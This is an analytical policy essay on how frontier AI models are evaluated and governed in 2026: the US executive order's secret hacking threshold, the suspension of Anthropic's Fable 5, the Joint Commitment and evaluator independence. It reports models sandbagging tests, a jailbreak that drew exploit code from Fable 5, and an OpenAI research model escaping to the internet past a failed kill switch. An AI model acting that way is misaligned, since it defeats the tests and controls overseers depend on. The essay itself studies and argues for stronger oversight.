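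Hiding an ability well is difficult, which is the best reason to trust low scores from weaker models. thezvi thinks that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but that underperformance from a lack of motivation would be harder to detect. Testers can train a model further on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. This training requires deeper access than outsiders usually get, and METR did not have that access for its October review.

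## Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the US government reviews before release. The White House has not published the rules for the review itself. Readers can learn much less about how the government selects models than about METR's reasoning on Anthropic's models, which they can follow and disagree with even though METR could not publish all its evidence.

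### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test and a review process. They are the Treasury; Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST has only a consulting role.

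The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number for this threshold and no description of the test's tasks. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model performed.

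The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Read strictly, this could mean that the Director just sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* both take it to mean that the Director also decides whether a given model has crossed it. In practice the Director probably does, since the order names nobody else to decide.

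The review is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen their defences. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than the public release date that some accounts use. Under the order, for example, the government would have seen Mythos Preview before Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners did. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order's wording.

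The order bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. This bar applies only to section 3. A later provision preserves the powers other laws give government departments, and the government used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework for the review was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. Government and industry staff went through the finished version the next day. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies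 taking part.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details of the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A small company that expects its next model to come near the threshold can't prepare, because it hasn't seen the rules that its largest competitors helped edit.

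The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. It is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Many unclassified government documents go unpublished, but the usual argument for keeping test material secret doesn't apply here, because publishing terms such as a nondisclosure clause would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test.

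The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted. The pages confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the White House science office director, was involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy and the government then reached an agreement, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

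The public learned more about who controls the testing than about its rules. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models that summer, so the pause was either short or limited to American models. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI would be an obvious body to check the NSA's work, and this arrangement makes it less independent of the people who commissioned that work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that officials and company leaders set deadlines on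 3 December, but these concern a nonbinding accord with the developers, not the classified threshold.

### The NSA sets the test and marks it

There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Publishing them would risk contamination. If the NSA's tasks use software flaws that the public doesn't know about, publishing them would also reveal those flaws to attackers.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Singapore's scoring error in the joint mathematics test was discovered only when other teams compared results. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark could make a dangerous model look harmless. The agency's staff may well catch such errors, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether they do.

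Secrecy also hides legitimate choices about how to test. A model's score can depend heavily on whether the tester averages results across attempts or counts a single success as a pass. A developer whose model scores near the threshold may have no way to find out which method the NSA used.

The NSA could publish much of its method without revealing any tasks. CAISI kept its PortBench tasks private but published the scores and explained how it turned them into an estimate of the lag between countries. The NSA could likewise disclose how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use, whether the model's safeguards are on and how staff check the tasks for faults. I think secrecy is easier to defend for the threshold than for the method, because a developer that knew the exact number could submit a version of its model that fell just short.

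The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects mainly that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. Nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch the agency's errors. The agency could also move the threshold after seeing a result, much as the developer in the invented hospital test could choose between 36 and 60 per cent.

The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after signing the order, President Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants a company's model because it is the best at hacking has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision, but the test and its results are both secret,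 so there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

### Outside assessors and what they would cost

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, which are research institutions that contractors run with government money. The candidates it suggests include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already work with the agencies involved. The assessors would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

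The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. This is an advantage over evaluators that companies hire themselves. The centers are much less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that they depend on federal support and must have a long-term strategic relationship with their sponsoring agency. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors some of the proposed assessors. A center could be very good at telling the NSA that a task is broken and still find it awkward to say that the Director made the wrong decision.

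The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That seems right about money, but time is more of a problem. The government gets at most 30 days with a model, and giving the assessor ten could leave the NSA with 20. A cheaper option would be for a center to audit the benchmark a few times a year, checking the tasks, the scoring and a sample of past decisions. This would find most of the broken tasks without delaying any launch, but it would catch a wrong decision about a particular model only afterwards.

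The second proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a strong hacking model is valuable to a bank or a security company, and no public criteria determine who gets that access. Publishing criteria would take little effort and reveal nothing about the test.

Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and the European Union declined to comment. UK AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June. If the US government now has to see each covered model first, UK AISI may get less time with it before release, or none.

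### What a hacking threshold leaves out

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model well below the threshold could still help someone make a biological weapon, or could itself sabotage its developer's safety research. The government still examines biological and chemical risks under CAISI's earlier agreements, but a worrying result in biology does not make a model "covered" under the order.

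Hacking ability may serve as a proxy for other abilities, since models that are good at one hard task are often good at others, but it is a rough one. CAISI put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about six months behind the American frontier overall but only four months behind in hacking. The mismatch could be much larger for a model built specifically for biology.

The framework may exclude some models regardless of their capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that it would exempt cheaper open models. There is a case for this, because small developers may not be able to afford a long government review and Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for one. But review before release is most useful for open models, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A company that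 hosts its own model can still add a filter or switch the model off after release. US and UK estimates put the leading open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the NSA set its threshold near the level of the best models in August 2026, open models could reach it by about April 2027.

The more serious gap concerns models that a company never releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who worry that AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the options staff are debating, including keeping future models for internal use,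 offering narrower products to fewer customers, and stopping the training of more powerful models.

Under the order, a developer can ask about any model "under development", including internal ones. The 30-day window, however, opens only if the developer plans a release. A developer that finds its model alarming and keeps it in-house makes a sensible decision about its customers, but the government then doesn't get the window in which it would have tested the model.

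Someone could steal an internal model, staff could misuse it, or it could act outside its limits, as an OpenAI research model did in September when it gained limited internet access. Yet the 30-day window would not open for Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. A better trigger would be the start of internal use, or when the developer's own tests show a large jump in ability. Developers would probably resist either trigger, because they would have to give the government access to unfinished work much more often.

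### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
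| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

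The concern turned out to be a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. It got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material. Several, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and all of them, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

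The government never published its order or its reasons, so most of this account comes from Anthropic, which lost sales. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the other side. Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. If those safeguards are easy to get past, the public has something close to Mythos 5. Three days after the launch, officials could not have been sure how far the technique would go. I find a short pause on those grounds defensible, but imposing it without written reasons, and on terms that covered every foreigner in the world, is harder to defend.

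Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often uses such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but the directive's breadth was unprecedented. So ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing, the administration had apparently imposed a licence requirement on an AI model under a different law.

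The suspension of Anthropic's models ended after the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, which makes it less clear why the old ones justified a suspension.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These include expanded early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them and computing power for government research. Anthropic says the commitments combine existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to know how much the government gained from the suspension. Bove (2026) called the result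 a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode predates the August framework and so does not test it directly, but it shows that taking part in voluntary testing offers limited protection. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still lost access three days after launch. A capability threshold would not have resolved the dispute either, because it was about safeguards. Tested with its safeguards off, Fable 5 should score the same as Mythos 5, although only Fable 5 was meant for the public.

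### Gaps in coverage and unofficial licensing

Critics of the order make two complaints that seem to contradict each other. The Congressional Research Service worries that the order may be too weak because major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding, and it puts sensitive details about models into government systems that attackers may target. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (on the legal site Lawfare), calls the order a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that companies can't decline in practice.

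Part of the disagreement is about which step is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that companies choose only whether to provide access, while the NSA can label a model "covered" without their consent. This is right for a model on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer. It is less convincing for an unreleased model, since the NSA can't run a benchmark without access.

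The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a company might still hesitate to ignore it after June, when the government took a rival's best model off the market with a letter. The Next Web describes the secret benchmark, undisclosed threshold and preview window as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications".

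Both complaints can be correct, because they apply to different companies. A large American developer that sells to the government and depends on Commerce for export permission has strong reasons to cooperate. A foreign developer, or one whose cheaper open model is exempt, has few such reasons. The clearest evidence for the licensing view would be a case where a company released a covered model without offering early access and then suffered for it. But the designations are secret, so outsiders might not recognise such a case.

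Under an official licensing system, a company would at least know what it had to prove, who would decide and how to appeal. The order explicitly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. On the day it lost access, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". A statute could bind developers that decline to take part and also limit what officials can do to those that participate. The Congressional Research Service presents mandatory testing of certain models before release as one option for Congress, and cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require it.

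## The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the independence of evaluators

On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders check their safety controls. President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes Trump comparing the commitment to a constitution, but it is not legally binding. Each company can apparently choose its own outside evaluator and keep the findings private.

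### Four layers of control

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the commitment's text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. An internal team must check that these controls work and that any problems get fixed.

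In the third layer, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The fourth is an independent committee of the company's own board, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The auditor's task is narrow because the company decides what it intended. In the invented hospital test, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test and applied its 50 per cent threshold without asking whether 36 per cent was the right score to compare with it. This kind of audit can still be valuable. For example, an outsider can try an emergency stop and discover that it doesn't work.

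The Commitment is more ambitious than Executive Order 14409 because it covers training. Its controls should also apply to models that a company never releases, unlike the order's 30-day window.

Trump also promised an oversight board but did not say who would sit on it, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The board appears to be separate from the committees of company directors. Until it has members and powers, nobody can judge whether it will be independent or useful.

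Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The pledge leaves room for later legislation, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so the voluntary pledge may have to last for some time.

### Calls to slow down, and OpenAI's pause

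The companies were under pressure from their own staff. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help secure more time to address the risks (Pielemeier 2026, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*). Incidents during hacking tests that summer, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, added to the pressure.

In September, Amodei called for slower development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. Amodei wanted safety requirements, including evaluations and audits, to become stricter as capabilities advanced. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were privately discussing an industry body to set common standards. With common rules, a cautious company would not have to slow down alone.

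On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to a TechSpot headline, the company's kill switch had failed. The pause lasted until 1 October, so it was still in force when Brockman signed the Commitment. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results).

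OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what the company had changed. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

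The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage without a legal order. But OpenAI itself decided when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach, while executives pushed for faster testing. A board committee like the one in the Commitment could make such warnings harder to ignore, provided the warnings reach the committee.

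### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has gone further than the Commitment's wording requires by giving METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team.

On 3 December, officials and company leaders set deadlines for a nonbinding accord, apparently the Joint Commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have also joined the voluntary Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December that the Ditchley Foundation drafted these ten principles for responsible development after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. Signing more principles is much weaker evidence of change than admitting METR's staff, because outsiders can't check how a company applies principles in private.

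### What independence would require

Eleven days before the White House signing, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a much more detailed set of terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum's letter welcomes company leaders' calls for embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside a company, and links to posts by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. But under the Commitment, companies agree only to "partner with" an outside auditor, which a two-week contract would satisfy.

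The table compares the published clauses on outside assessment and the board committee with the Forum's conditions.

| Issue | Joint Commitment | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders assess | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | The models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguards |
| Number of evaluators | At least one | Several organisations with different expertise |
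| Ownership | "Independent", without a definition | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies |
| Payment | No condition | Nothing that depends on the findings |
| Conflicts of interest | No condition | No other significant business with frontier AI companies; evaluators disclose and reduce conflicts |
| Editorial control | No condition | The evaluator has full control |
| Access | No condition | Equivalent to that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, except for sensitive customer and third-party data |
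| Publication | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | Findings and evidence become public after a time-limited redaction process |
| Retaliation | No condition | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding |

The two documents agree most closely on reporting to directors. The Forum wants evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered" communication with the board, and under the Commitment a committee of directors receives the auditors' reports, so directors who have been warned can't later claim they didn't know.

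The Forum's condition on payment allows a developer to pay for its own evaluation, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. The Forum therefore also wants funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it doesn't specify who should provide it.

Editorial control is also hard to guarantee, because the Forum would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Those grounds could cover much of what evaluators learn inside an AI company, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment suggest.

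Embedding also creates a risk that evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day, and need their help, will start to share their assumptions. The Forum's answer is to embed several organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements. This seems sensible, although it will be expensive and there may not be enough qualified people.

More than 100 people had signed the letter when the Forum published it, and over 200 by November. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. Many other signatories work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business and legal protection if developers accepted the terms. This interest is no reason to reject the terms, most of which would be normal in a financial audit. But the letter is much more specific about what companies owe evaluators than about how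 evaluators should prove their competence.

The Forum has a separate standard for third-party assessments, AEF-1, which the letter cites as an example of how to codify such conditions. The listed early adopters are Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which evaluate AI systems. AEF-1 gives evaluators agreed terms to insist on, in addition to the promises developers make in the Commitment. But a developer that dislikes those terms can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted them. The signatories could largely prevent this by agreeing to hire only evaluators that meet AEF-1 or an equally strict standard.

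### Five decisions the company keeps

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, says that a company cooperating voluntarily can still hold back a new model until its launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when a public body's safety assessment contradicts its own. The broader argument against voluntary schemes is that a company makes a series of decisions about an evaluation, any of which can keep an unwelcome result from becoming known.

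If a company refuses to take part in an evaluation, there may be no result. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The White House had reportedly asked developers to keep new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but the episode showed that even a willing company may withdraw at another government's request.

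The company next chooses which evaluator to hire, and it can influence the result through that choice without bribing or misleading anybody. In the hospital test, an evaluator that averages across attempts would report a score of 36 per cent, well below the threshold, while one that counts any success would report 60 per cent.

Hiring several evaluators makes the problem worse if the company can choose which report to publish. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each competent evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. One evaluator would miss it 30 per cent of the time. With three evaluators working independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so a company that publishes only its most favourable report could hide the flaw about two-thirds of the time. The Forum's demand for several evaluators helps only if all of them can publish their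 findings.

The company then decides what to show, and can offer an older version, keep the safeguards on, or leave out an internal model. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, is about how to make the results useful now that key companies have committed to giving outsiders access to their operations. Evaluators with access to a company's computers still have to decide which harm to study and what result would change their minds. They also need tasks that are hard enough, as METR found with Mythos 5.

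Brookings researchers also worked with the Council on Foreign Relations on a set of principles, *Trust Needs Evidence*, which 141 people had signed by November. According to Pielemeier, the principles call for shared standards so that results can be compared internationally. Without such standards, one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI could each have excellent access and still be unable to tell which company's models are riskier.

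After the evaluation, the company may be able to decide whether to publish the result. If buyers know that a company has a result and won't share it, they should assume that it is bad, which gives every company except the one with the worst result a reason to publish. This incentive depends on outsiders knowing that the test took place. Companies could announce each evaluation before it starts, as Active Site did with its biology trial, but the published clauses don't require them to.

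Finally, the company decides whether to act on the findings. It can publish a worrying one, promise to monitor the problem and still launch on schedule. Even an evaluator with full editorial control can't stop the release, though it can embarrass the company.

If a company makes the responsible choice 80 per cent of the time at each of the five decisions, and the choices are independent, an unwelcome result leads to action in only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of cases. In practice the choices are probably related, since a company that hires a demanding evaluator is also more likely to publish. If the same fifth of companies failed at every step and the rest never did, the figure would be 80 per cent, but all the failures would be at the companies that most needed checking.

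### Making refusal costly

Defenders of voluntary schemes can reply that a company is not free to refuse in practice if refusing would lose it customers or insurance, or get it sued. Accounting firms and standards bodies often have this kind of influence without any power to punish.

Governments can use their buying power to require assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help set assurance requirements for sensitive uses such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the assurance firms that meet those requirements. This would work best where buyers can choose from several good models, and it would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

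Courts may also make carelessness more expensive. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and that the plaintiffs argue the incident's autonomous nature is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

But liability can also discourage testing. A written report of a flaw found before launch would be very useful to somebody suing the developer, so a company worried about lawsuits might prefer not to commission one. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to run a reasonable test as seriously as a failure to act on its results.

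Insurers could require an evaluation before they cover a developer or a business that uses its models. A co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company signed the Forum's letter, so there is some interest in that industry. The risk will be hard to price because insurers have little experience of losses caused by AI agents and the worst losses could be more than any insurer could pay.

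The best precedent for the optimists is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry created in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed much of INPO's influence to the industry's knowledge that another serious accident anywhere could threaten every plant.

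INPO also has powerful institutions behind it. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and federal rules require operators to carry insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. The Commission closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed for new leadership, and the company's top executives left the following year.

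INPO's confidential reports suggest that not every finding has to be public. A confidential result can still change a company's behaviour if it reaches rivals, an insurer or a regulator that can act on it. Under the Joint Commitment's published terms, results go only to the company's own directors, so publication matters more for AI developers than for nuclear operators.

The industries differ in other ways that make INPO hard to copy. In 1979, most American electric utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An accident at one developer does some damage to the others, as the summer's incidents showed, but the rewards for getting ahead may be much greater. The industry body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic discussed could provide common inspectors. To match INPO,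 it would also need an insurer that used the inspectors' grades and a regulator able to stop a company that ignored them.

### A clearinghouse to assign and pay auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the White House signing, addresses the second of the five decisions, the choice of evaluator. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay fees to help finance the system.

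An auditor in this system would have less reason to please the company it examined, because that company wouldn't choose it for the next job. The system would also help provide the secure funding the Forum wants. Accreditation would add a check on evaluators' competence, which the Forum's letter mostly leaves out.

Good evidence for this approach comes from another field. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once,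 so it can't show how much random assignment contributed by itself.

The Gujarat factories also had to be audited, while the clearinghouse's fee scheme is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The proposal deals well with who hires and pays the auditor, but it would need a law, or customers who insist on audits, to bring in a company that won't take part.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. It therefore wants Congress to have agencies oversee private auditors, which would do the technical work. This would give officials fewer chances to alter a finding, but they could still favour a company by accrediting a weak auditor or assigning a friendly one. Assigning auditors at random from a public list would make such favouritism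 harder.

### Two arguments for staying voluntary

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives qualified support to the companies' approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. That is a fair view of a first step, particularly when Congress is unlikely to pass anything stronger soon. Developers also know their systems better than anyone else and can change a test in days, while a statute may take years.

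Trump made a weaker argument for self-policing when he said frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine them. That complexity is a good reason to give outsiders more time and access rather than rely on people who profit from the models.

The signatories could show that their self-regulation is serious by naming their auditors, publishing the contract terms on payment and editorial control, and listing the directors on each committee. These disclosures wouldn't reveal how to build or misuse a model. A company that refused to make them would give outsiders little reason to trust its audit.

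UK AISI also favours a voluntary approach, but for the technical content of the rules. Its October plan follows the British prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. In the plan, AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing these systems. It proposes to work with developers, governments and technical bodies such as CAISSI on best practice for developing the systems.

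This could correct the main weakness in the Commitment's third layer. If developers and governments agreed on what good controls during training look like, an auditor could compare a company's controls with that description as well as with the company's own intentions. For example, an auditor can already check whether OpenAI's halt system works within 35 seconds, but needs an outside standard to judge whether 35 seconds is fast enough.

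AISI may be avoiding mandatory requirements because it believes voluntary practice will develop faster, but it also depends on the developers' goodwill. It published the plan on 12 October, a day after the Telegraph reported that AISI had regained access to new American models. Demanding legal powers over those companies then would have been awkward.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should become less dependent on early access. They suggest it could support the wider testing industry by developing Inspect, its free evaluation software, and by researching ways to verify what AI systems and agents have done. This work is worthwhile and no developer can easily block it, but it would not replace early testing. Even with better software, the government can't find out what an unreleased model can do if the developer won't let anyone run it.

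The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the British government to go further. One gap it identifies is that the government lacks statutory powers to obtain models, verify safety claims independently and halt deployment. The committee also acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer might respond by launching there later or not at all.

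## The European Union's rules and evaluation as a legal duty

The European Union already has most of the powers that the British committee wants. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a model, order changes and take it off the European market. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not announced an evaluation of any model.

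### Which models the law covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

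*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the line.

A developer can do this calculation before training begins, whereas a threshold based on test scores, like the NSA's, can only be applied to a working model. Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met.

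But computation is only a rough guide to danger. A small model built for biology could fall far below the threshold, and might not count as general-purpose at all. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A company whose model is above it can try to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In practice, capability tests affect the classification mostly when someone disputes the result based on computation.

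### What developers must do, and by when

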